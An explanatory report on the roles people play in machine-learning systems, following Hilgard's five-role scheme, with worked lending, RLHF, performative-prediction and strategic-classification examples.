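# Roles people take in machine-learning systems: data source, adversary, fallback, auditor and collaborator

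## Five ways people take part in a machine-learning system

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such rules to sort loan applications, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. People's past conduct supplies the examples, the finished rule sorts their applications and medical records, and other people, such as loan officers, nurses and judges, act on the result. Hilgard's Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning for Humans* (2021), sorts the people around such systems into five roles, which are auditors, fallbacks, static data distributions, adversaries and collaborators. Each role carries an assumption about what the person will do, and if that assumption is wrong, the system can score well in testing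 but work poorly in use.

### The parts of a system

Before lending money, a lender wants to know which applicants will repay. It has files on past borrowers. Each file contains facts the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debt and length of credit history, which practitioners call *features*. The file also records whether the borrower repaid, which is the *label*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls a row of features together with its label a labeled example. A new applicant's row has features but no label yet. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, describe lending the same way, with credit history as the input and default within two years as the outcome.

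*Training* turns the files into a *model*, a formula with many adjustable numbers. The program computes a prediction for each past borrower and compares it with the label. The *loss* measures the gap between the two. It is small if the model gave a high chance of repayment to someone who repaid, and large if it gave the same chance to someone who defaulted. The program adjusts the numbers to lower the total loss, and repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling. The result is a function R(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome Y to expect for people with features X. If Y is 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults, R(X) estimates the chance of repayment. *Deployment* begins when the lender starts running the model on live applications. The model's output for a new applicant is a *prediction*.

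A prediction leaves the *decision* still to make. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, work through the difference for a bank. Let p be the chance that the applicant repays, α the bank's profit if that happens, β its loss if the applicant defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by putting the money to another use. A loan is then worth pα − (1 − p)β on average, and a refusal is worth γ. The loan is the better choice when pα − (1 − p)β is greater than γ, which rearranges to:

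p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

In an invented example, a bank makes £1,000 on a repaid loan, loses £4,000 on a default and has an alternative worth £200. The cutoff for the predicted chance of repayment is then 4,200 / 5,000, or 0.84. If the bank raises its interest rate so that a repaid loan brings in £2,000, the cutoff falls to 4,200 / 6,000, or 0.70. The bank refuses an applicant with a predicted chance of 0.75 at the old rate and lends to them at the new one, though the model and the prediction haven't changed. (This assumes that the higher rate doesn't make people more likely to default, which in practice it may.) Scantamburlo and colleagues add that people can check a prediction for accuracy but have to judge a decision by its purpose and consequences, because it has no recorded right answer. They also note that the people who build the model and the people who decide often work in different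 departments, or even different companies.

The *subject* is the person the model makes a prediction about, here the loan applicant. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large dataset of web images, notes that the subject may or may not also appear in the training data. An applicant who has never borrowed before does not. The *decision-maker* acts on the model's output. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe this person as having the power to accept or reject people for an opportunity they seek. At the lender, this is a loan officer or, where software approves loans automatically, the managers who set the cutoff.

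The decision also affects what data the lender gets. The lender learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. Raji and colleagues use the standard name for this, selective labels. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) points out that a model trained on such records comes with no guarantee about the kinds of applicant missing from them.

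### Three questions that separate the roles

A loan officer who reviews a model's predictions and an applicant who tidies up a credit record before applying need different things from the model's designers. Three questions distinguish their roles: who makes the final decision, whether training uses the person's response to the machine, and whether the person changes behaviour because of the machine. The questions are this report's interpretation of how the diagrams for each role in Hilgard's dissertation differ. Another classification, in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), sorts human involvement by the stage of development at which it happens.

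The table gives the answers each kind of design assumes, which may differ from what people actually do. "Static data source" is a plainer name for what Hilgard calls a static data distribution.

| Role | At the lender | Who makes the final decision? | Does the training use the person's response? | Does the person change behaviour because of the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static data source | A past borrower whose file helped to train the model | The model, or the officer who uses it | No, only the past record | The designers assume not |
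| Adversary | An applicant who rearranges debts to get a higher score | The model | Yes: the lender anticipates the change, or retrains after it | Yes, to get a better result |
| Fallback | An officer who receives only the applications that the model passes on | The officer on those, the model on all the others | Partly: some designs use a record of how accurate the officer is | The designers mostly assume not |
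| Auditor | An officer who sees each prediction and accepts or changes it, or an examiner who tests the finished model | The officer on single loans; the examiner judges the model | No | Yes, but the training takes no account of it |
| Collaborator | An officer whose decisions, made with the model's help, go back into its training | The officer | Yes, through the quality of the officer's decisions | Yes, and the training adapts to it |

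Hilgard uses "adversary" for anyone whose actions work against a model's objective, even without malice. One example is an applicant who follows a finance website's tips on using a credit card and raises his score without becoming any more reliable at paying his debts. People who attack a system on purpose, including those a company hires to do so, are more obvious examples.

The fallback role is the least clear-cut of the five. In the early methods that Hilgard reviews, the designers fixed both the model and the person's accuracy in advance and trained only a second component that chooses which cases to pass on. Later methods train both components together and use information about how well the person performs, so that the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. One variant allows for the person doing better when fewer cases arrive. These methods use information about the person's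 skill but not about how the person responds to advice, because a fallback gets no advice.

### Why four of the roles leave something out

Hilgard built her classification to support the argument that people and machines have different strengths that ought to combine well, but that many existing ways of combining them place "restrictive assumptions" on the people involved. A model can take in far more records than a person and applies the same standard to all of them, while a person may know how the records came about. She recounts a case in which a model trained on hospital data associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors knew that hospitals treated asthma patients much more aggressively because their risk was higher. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

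The assumption about how people respond to the system differs by role. A lender that treats borrowers as a static data source assumes that its rule does not affect how they manage their money. Work on adversaries drops that assumption, but often assumes instead that people's responses change only how they appear to the system. In strategic classification, the lender chooses its rule expecting applicants to adjust their features to suit it, and the usual model assumes that these adjustments never change an applicant's actual risk. But a borrower who pays off a debt because the score rewards it may really have become safer. Performative prediction, a related line of work on models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict, does allow for such real changes. It still measures success by accuracy, however, and Hilgard objects that nobody checks whether the subjects end up better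 or worse off.

Fallbacks are limited because either the officer or the machine handles each case alone. An officer who takes over a difficult application gets no help from the model, which may contain useful information even where its prediction is unreliable. Auditors do see the machine's output, but the designers assume they will use it sensibly. Hilgard cites research in which people followed algorithmic recommendations less often than would have been best, and other research in which judges relied on risk scores selectively, to the detriment of minority defendants. The training doesn't account for either habit because it ends before the auditor gets involved.

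Only the collaborator's design trains the machine on the result of the joint decision. For applicants with features x and true outcome y, ordinary training chooses the model f that minimizes the average loss ℓ(y, f(x)). If the function h describes how the officer turns what appears on the screen into a decision, training for a collaborator chooses the f that minimizes the average of ℓ(y, h(f(x))). Hilgard calls this average the *pipeline loss*, which measures errors in the final decision, after machine and person have both contributed.

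The two aims can favour different models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an officer accepts a model's verdict when the model is confident and decides the other cases herself, getting about 60% of them right. Model A is right on 80 of 100 applications. It is confident about 50 and right on 45 of those. The officer gets 30 of the other 50 right, so the lender makes 75 correct decisions. Model B is right on only 78 applications, but it is confident about 70 and right on 63 of those. The officer gets 18 of the other 30 right, so the lender makes 81 correct decisions. A lender that compared the two models in isolation would buy A, even though it would make more correct decisions with B.

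Hilgard takes this point from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who showed that a model can serve its user better if it gives up some accuracy on cases where the user would reject its advice anyway, in exchange for more cases where it is both confident and right. She acknowledges that those experiments used mathematical models of people instead of real users. She expects the gap between the two aims to be wider with real users, because their judgments of risk and of their own ability are less regular than a formula. That is a reasonable guess, but if it is right, h is also harder to determine. She later built a decision aid on this principle and tested it with people.

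Evidence from systems in use partly supports the argument. Raji and colleagues describe a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a reported AUC above 0.80. (AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.) When outside researchers checked the model on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those who had sepsis. It also raised so many false alarms that staff grew tired of the alerts and distrusted the model. The missed cases are a failure of prediction, and training on the users' behaviour would not obviously have helped. The staff's fatigue is closer to Hilgard's concern, because a model that alerts too often loses the attention it depends on, and testing the model alone would not show this.

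Raji and colleagues draw a different practical lesson from cases like this. They want organisations to measure, by randomised trials where possible, whether a deployed model improves decisions and outcomes. A lender could do that while its officers remained auditors in Hilgard's sense. It would compare loans made with and without the model and keep whichever arrangement worked better, without needing an account of how its officers think. Such a trial can show that the officers misuse the predictions, but it can't produce a model that suits them better. Training on the pipeline loss is meant to produce one, but it requires asking people for decisions repeatedly while the model is still changing, which Hilgard names as one of the greatest hurdles.

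### The shorter list, job titles and automation

Hilgard's abstract and conclusion use only three roles: model user, model subject and model auditor. These roles follow the chapters of the dissertation and describe a person's relation to the model. The five-role list adds what the designers assume about that person. A subject may be a static data source if the designers expect no reaction, or an adversary if they expect one. A user who decides loans with the model's help is an auditor if the training ignored how she uses it and a collaborator if the training took that into account. "Auditor" also has a slightly different meaning in each list. In the five-role list, it covers the officer who accepts or changes single predictions, while in the three-role list it mainly means someone who inspects a model for faults such as racial bias.

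A role differs from a job title. The same loan officer is an auditor while she checks the model's predictions and a fallback while she decides the applications it leaves to her. Readers also learn little about a person's job from the word "auditor". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on AI audits, found that most authors use the word without giving the person's position, qualifications or skills. A role also differs from a level of automation, which is the share of the work that software does. A person can be an auditor at every level: *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) divides one auditor's work into tasks that software completes alone, tasks where software drafts and the auditor decides, and tasks that the auditor does without help.

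## People as a fixed source of data

Past borrowers are one example of people as a fixed source of data. Others label photographs for an image classifier, choose films while a recommendation system records their choices, or tell a chatbot company which of two answers they prefer. Hilgard observes that until fairly recently most machine learning on human data assumed that such people would not react to the model.

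Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write the standard training problem roughly like this:

θ* = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with cases Z drawn from D

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, Z for a case with features X and outcome Y, ℓ for the loss, and D for the distribution of cases (which kinds occur and how often). People enter the formula only through D. The formula gives a useful model if new cases come from the same D as the recorded ones, each case has one right value of Y, and putting the model into use does not change D.

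### Cases the record leaves out

New cases can differ from old ones simply because the setting changes. Hilgard cites research on neural networks that learned to find pneumonia in chest x-rays. The networks often used features of the image that showed which hospital and department had taken it. Because some departments see sicker patients than others, these features helped predict pneumonia in the original data but were a poor guide elsewhere.

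Even if nothing changes over time, a lender's past decisions limit its data, because it observes repayment only for the loans it made. These selective labels let it estimate E[Y | X, loan made], but it needs E[Y | X] for everyone who applies. The two are equal if past loan officers used only the features in the file, but can differ if they also used other information.

In a made-up example, 200 applicants have almost no credit history. Officers lent to 50 of them, all of whom had mentioned a relative willing to cover missed payments, which the file does not record. Of these 50, 45 repaid. Of the 150 whom the officers refused, 90 would have repaid. The model estimates a 90% repayment rate from the 50 loans, but the rate for the whole group is 135 in 200, or 67.5%. Because 90% is above the bank's earlier cutoff of 0.84, the model approves all 200. If each repaid loan gains £1,000 and each default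 loses £4,000, the officers' 50 loans earned £25,000, while the model's 200 would lose £125,000.

Testing on old loans would not reveal the mistake, since every old loan passed through the same filter. The lender could instead lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. In this example each such loan loses £1,000 on average, so 20 of them would cost about £20,000, and the estimate could still be off by about 20 percentage points either way. That is a lot to pay for a rough estimate, but much less than the loss it might prevent.

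Police records have a similar gap, and software can perpetuate it. Predictive policing programs use past crime data to suggest where to send patrols, but, as Hilgard explains, the data contain only the crimes that people reported or that officers saw. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a week, and the police record offences in proportion to the patrols they send. If district A starts with 60% of the patrols, the records show 60 offences there and 40 in district B. A program that follows the records sends 60% of the patrols to A again, and the next week's records appear to confirm the choice. If it sends A more than a proportional share, the difference between the districts' records grows. This loop runs even if the amount of crime doesn't change. Perdomo and colleagues mention that extra patrols may also have the opposite effect, by deterring crime where the model predicted it.

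### Majority votes and real disagreement

Some labels record facts, such as whether a borrower repaid, while others record judgements, such as whether a comment is abusive. Because judgements can be mistaken, developers often ask several raters about each case and keep the majority's answer. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and with five such raters it is right 94.2% of the time. But voting only helps if each rater does better than chance. If three raters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

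The gain also shrinks if raters share their mistakes. Suppose a badly worded instruction leads every rater to mislabel the same 10% of cases, and each rater independently gets eight in nine of the others right. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 90%. Checking how often the raters agree won't expose the problem, because they all give the same wrong label in the cases affected by the instruction.

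Developers may turn to experts for better labels. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that involved experts and found that many never defined "expert". The papers rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification, and mostly used experts for tasks that draw on textbook knowledge, such as labelling. The review also cites a study in which different communities of experts gave significantly different labels to the same hate-speech data, a disagreement that greater skill doesn't settle.

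Some cases have no single right label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. If the label is set by majority vote, the data keep only the view that more raters held.

Several methods preserve disagreement among raters. The simplest trains the model on the proportion of votes, often called a soft label. If three raters in five call a comment abusive, the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6. The loss −[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)], where p is the model's predicted probability that the comment is abusive, is smallest at p = 0.6, so the model learns to predict the split. Another method gives the model a separate output for each rater or group of raters, so that a website can give more weight to the outputs for people like its own users. This method needs many labels from each person or group. The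 website must also decide whose view should count, since a moderator has to either keep the comment or remove it.

Keeping every answer makes sense only if the answers express opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often do not, because people answer questions on which they have no view or make up a view from the context. In two datasets of human feedback for chatbots, they removed the annotators (people who label data) whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average, so a shift that large suggests that the inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction, and the paper reports such a bias. The result does not prove that the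 remaining annotators were right, since removing people also changes whose opinions are left, but it is a good reason to ask the same person the same question twice before treating an unusual answer as a minority view.

### Letting the model choose the questions

Labels cost money, so active learning tries to reduce the number needed. Developers train a model on a few labelled cases and run it on a large pool of unlabelled ones. The software selects the cases on which the model is least certain, which for a yes-or-no label are those with a predicted chance closest to 0.5. A person labels them, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes the person as an oracle who answers questions while the system controls the learning.

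An insurer, for example, might want to learn the size above which its assessor sends a claim for inspection. It has 1,000 past claims in order of size. If it asks the assessor about the middle claim, then about the middle of whichever half still contains the boundary, and so on, it needs only ten questions, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 positions. The method depends heavily on the assessor's accuracy, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If the assessor answers correctly 80% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Taking the majority answer of three equally accurate, independent assessors on every question raises the chance to about 33%, but requires 30 answers instead of ten.

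Practical active-learning methods tolerate some labelling errors, but they still mostly select borderline cases, where people are most likely to make mistakes or disagree. The selected cases also don't represent the pool they came from, so the insurer could not use them to estimate how many claims need inspection overall. Natarajan and colleagues object that active learning assumes people want to work as efficient labelling machines.

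### From preferences to a reward model

Chatbot developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjust it to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how annotators rank different outputs by some criterion, and how developers combine the rankings if more than one person rated the same output. Often a rater sees just two answers and records the better one, a choice that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls a pairwise preference label. Although the rater is judging the model's work, the developers use the choice as one more piece of training data.

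These choices train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of −log P over all of them. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

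The effect on minority opinion comes mostly from the last step, the penalized training. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. The reward model scores the detailed answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which preserves the split. But the penalized training, if it reaches its best solution, weights the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote each kind of answer half the time and λ is 0.1, the odds in favour of the detailed answer become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives the detailed answer 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the brief one. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, still depends on the same preference data.

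Training can magnify a shared bias in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several such biases, including a tendency to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent but wrong answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds paid annotators' working conditions as a possible source of bias, and argues that the language model can amplify any distortion the reward model has absorbed. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis that companies could test, so it is a reason to record rating conditions more than evidence of how much they matter.

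### When predictions change the outcome

A film recommender partly shapes the viewing data it learns from. It shows popular films to more people, more people watch them, and the films look even more popular in the next round of data. Hilgard notes that this can make the model seem more accurate in the short run, but in the long run it reduces the variety of what people see and gives creators less reason to make anything new.

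Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that estimates a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. To describe this, they replace the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from using the model with parameters θ. The average loss after deployment is the *performative risk*:

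PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The model now affects both the predictions and the data used to test them. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Formally, θ_PS is stable if it minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

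Many organisations respond to changing data by retraining on whatever came in since the last model. Imagine a bookshop that forecasts weekly sales of a novel and gives it display space to match. Average sales are 10 copies plus half the last forecast. The shop starts with a forecast of 0 and sells 10 copies on average. Retrained on those sales, the model forecasts 10, and the extra display space brings average sales to 15. The next forecasts are 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20, where the forecast and the average agree because 10 + 20/2 = 20. The distance from 20 halves each time. Other strengths of influence give different results:

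| Average sales | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + half the last forecast | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approach 20 |
| 10 − half the last forecast | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approach 6.67 |
| 10 + the last forecast | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Grow without limit |
| 10 − the last forecast | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternate for ever |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which repeated retraining converges. They call the data ε-sensitive if changing θ by one unit shifts the distribution by at most ε, where the size of a shift is the smallest average distance the cases must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. For the loss, β limits how quickly the slope can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies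 the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the bookshop's forecast with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5 in the first two rows of the table and exactly 1 in the last two. They also show that the condition is tight, since retraining can fail to converge if any one of its parts is missing.

A stable model is not always the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same algebra works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have X = 1 and the rest have X = −1. The model predicts a chance of repayment of 0.5 + θX, and the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term is the effect of the prediction itself. The stable model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. It predicts that 25% of applicants with X = −1 will repay, and 25% do. The optimal model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 0.33. It predicts that 17% of them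 will repay, and 23% do. The optimal model therefore underestimates these applicants' chance of repaying and also makes them less likely to repay than the stable model does. Its squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because outcomes are easier to predict when their chances are further from 50%. This illustrates Hilgard's complaint that such methods measure accuracy and ignore what happens to the people.

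How far a stable model can be from an optimal one depends on the problem. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and the data are not very sensitive to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can otherwise be far from optimal, and develop ways to minimize performative risk directly. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) cites work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining settled far from the optimum, or never settled, under simple and realistic shifts, especially with limited data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining converges on a wider range of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest.

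### Finding the effect in real data

The credit-scoring experiment by Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but calculated the applicants' reactions from a formula in which applicants adjust their features to please the lender, a special case of performative prediction. Finding out whether a working system changes outcomes is harder, because its accuracy record can mislead. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a patient will die. Doctors then give the patient palliative instead of curative care, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct whether the illness or the change in treatment caused the death.

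A randomised comparison can separate the two explanations. If doctors or lenders act on the prediction for a randomly chosen group and not for everyone else, any systematic difference in outcomes comes from acting on it. Random assignment is easy to arrange for interest rates but much harder to defend when patients are dying. *Actions Have Consequences* borrows the randomised comparison from drug trials to look for performative effects while an organisation is still collecting its data, and reports finding little earlier work on that setting. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses whether a model's own predictions are causing the changes seen in a continuous stream of cases.

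*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses records from Germany's public employment service. If a model predicts that someone is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, the service is more likely to give that person a place on a training course. A good course helps them find work sooner, which can make the prediction wrong. The paper derives limits on how large a model's error can become on new data. These limits depend on the sample size n and the number m of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. The paper calls m/n the performative response rate. The service can use the limits to judge how far to trust the model as people respond to its predictions, but they don't measure how much sooner anyone found a job.

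*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes a matrix for organisations that have not yet measured anything. It places each use of a model by how strongly that use changes the data and how serious the consequences are. This is a sensible way to choose which system to examine first, but each system's position is an estimate until somebody runs a test.

### Raters who use language models

People who produce labels also respond to AI by using it to do the work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey about drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and pasting to find written answers that a language model had probably helped to produce. Under 10% of participants on Prolific gave such answers, compared with over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both sites are marketplaces for small paid online tasks. On Prolific, the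 researchers asked one group of 50 not to use AI and found no suspected use in that group. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced the use of AI but also lowered the quality of the data. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm which answers came from a language model, and they studied survey answers, so their figures can't simply be applied to raters. Raters who click on one of two options also leave less evidence of AI use than people who write answers.

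Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed them. Most of the 44 excluded the answers, but about one in seven kept them with no special treatment. Data from online workers do reach models, since 38 of the 100 had collected written answers to train one.

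Evidence about the people who rate chatbots is more anecdotal. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, which hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 to help train AI systems, makes them install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman said the software guards against contractors using AI to critique the AI, and that the company had caught some doing so. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI's raters had cheated with AI. Neither source shows how common this is. These contractors appear to be saving effort, unlike attackers who plant bad data on purpose, but both make the training data worse.

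Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how AI suggestions change the labels people choose. They hired 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. When raters worked without suggestions, the group's tags overlapped by 40% with those suggested by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five raters agreed on 8% of the suggested tags when they worked without suggestions, and on up to 38% when they saw them. The suggestions made raters more confident but not faster.

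The new labels changed the findings. The unaided group applied a tag for people who based their decisions on data to 4 of 200 excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19. The new labels also made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's tags are right with how many of the right tags it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. People who secretly consult a chatbot may rely on it more or less than these raters, who saw the suggestions openly and could ignore them. The experiment also used a task on which people often disagree, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might be less influenced by the suggestions.

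Majority voting gives little protection against this. If two of three raters copy the same chatbot, the majority is always the chatbot's answer, whatever the third person thinks. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, so are the labels, whereas three independent people with the same accuracy would reach 89.6% by majority vote. Having raters use different chatbots may not help much, since in the same experiment the tags suggested by GPT-4 agreed better with those of Llama, a model from Meta, than with those of unaided people (F1 of 0.62 against 0.47). The same question of shared mistakes arises when developers use machine labels openly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, language models labelled preferences under guidelines adapted from those for the human annotators.

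Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect raters who copy a language model's answers when the labels are simple choices. The company asks a language model the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, it measures how often two raters agree on the same question, then subtracts how often their answers to different questions match. Suppose the language model called every comment in a group abusive, 70% of them really are, and honest raters are right 90% of the time. Two honest raters agree 82% of the time on the same comment and 55% of the time across different comments, so they score 0.27. A rater who copies the language model always answers "abusive", agrees with an honest rater 66% of the time in both comparisons, and scores zero.

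Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheating. The method was the most reliable of those they compared for finding people who copy, or answer at random, on some or all of the questions. It is less reliable at catching raters who form an opinion first and then decide whether to report it or the machine's answer. The guarantee for that case holds only if different answers from language models have almost nothing in common beyond what the company's own sample reveals, and in the tests they usually had more in common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching such raters may take many questions whose answers the company already knows, which are hard to write about preferences.

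## People who change their behaviour to get a better decision

A loan applicant who learns what raises a credit score may gain a loan, while a rater who copies a chatbot's answers saves a few minutes, so the applicant has a much stronger reason to change what the model sees. In 2018, about 27% of adults in Kenya had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender, and many of these lenders score people by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that manipulation became commonplace as borrowers learned which habits raised their credit limits. In strategic classification, a lender treats applicants as adversaries and plans for such changes in advance.

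### A game in which the lender moves first

Brückner and Scheffer published one of the first versions in 2011, with spam filters in mind. Hardt and colleagues then set out the game that later papers build on, in *Strategic Classification* (2015). It has two players, a Jury that classifies and a Contestant who wants a favourable result. With a lender as the Jury and its applicants as the Contestant, the game has three steps:

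1. The lender publishes a rule f, which accepts some sets of features and rejects the rest.
2. An applicant with features x sees the rule and may change them to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
3. The lender applies the rule to x′.

If a loan is worth 1 to the applicant, the applicant's payoff is f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The lender's payoff is its accuracy, P[f(x′) = h(x)], where h(x) is 1 if the applicant is creditworthy and 0 otherwise. In this game, changing the features does not affect creditworthiness, so h depends only on the original features x.

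In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a move before the other replies. The lender solves the game backwards, first working out how applicants would reply to each possible rule, then picking the rule that is most accurate after they have replied. That rule and the applicants' best replies to it form the equilibrium.

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those who start at 0.5 or above are creditworthy. Raising a score costs 4 per unit, and a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. An applicant with a score x below the cutoff t will therefore raise it to t if 4(t − x) is at most 1, so the lender accepts everyone who started at t − 0.25 or above. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts everyone who started at 0.25 or above, and a third of its loans go to people who are not creditworthy. With a cutoff of 0.75, it accepts exactly the creditworthy applicants, so 0.75 is the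 equilibrium.

The stricter cutoff doesn't reduce gaming, since a quarter of all applicants inflate their scores under either rule. When the cutoff is 0.5, they are people who should not get a loan. When it is 0.75, they are creditworthy people with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, who now have to inflate their scores to get the loans they deserve. Inflating has an average cost of 0.5 for each of these creditworthy applicants. Those with scores above 0.75 have no such cost, so the average over all creditworthy applicants is 0.25.

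A single score makes the lender's problem easy. With many features, finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, and one fallback is to look for a rule that is better only than similar rules. Hardt and colleagues instead restricted the costs of changing features and proved that the best rule is then always a threshold. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, for any two sets of features, this restriction makes changing one into the other free in at least one direction. If one applicant has a long credit history and large debts, and another has a short history and no debts, at least one of them could match the other's file at no cost.

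The equilibrium also depends on the lender keeping its promise. Suppose a lender promises to give a feature little weight because people can fake it. Fewer people then fake it, so the feature becomes more informative, and the lender would now do better to give it more weight than it promised. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, treat search engines and government programmes as able to keep such a promise. In a competitive market such as lending, they expect decisions to settle on whatever is best after people have responded. The game therefore describes a state benefit better than it describes one bank among many.

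### Who pays for a stricter cutoff

Milli and colleagues gave the cost to deserving applicants a name, *social burden*, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). It is the least that a truly qualified person must spend, on average, to get a favourable decision:

B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | y = 1]

In the lending example this comes to 4(t − 0.5)² for any cutoff t of 0.5 or more. The lender can trade burden against accuracy by choosing a cutoff between the two extremes.

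| Cutoff | Lender accepts from | Share of all applicants wrongly accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 15% | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 |

The last five points of accuracy burden applicants the most. Milli and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off between accuracy and the burden on applicants holds in general, and conclude that a designer should weigh it before making a rule robust to gaming.

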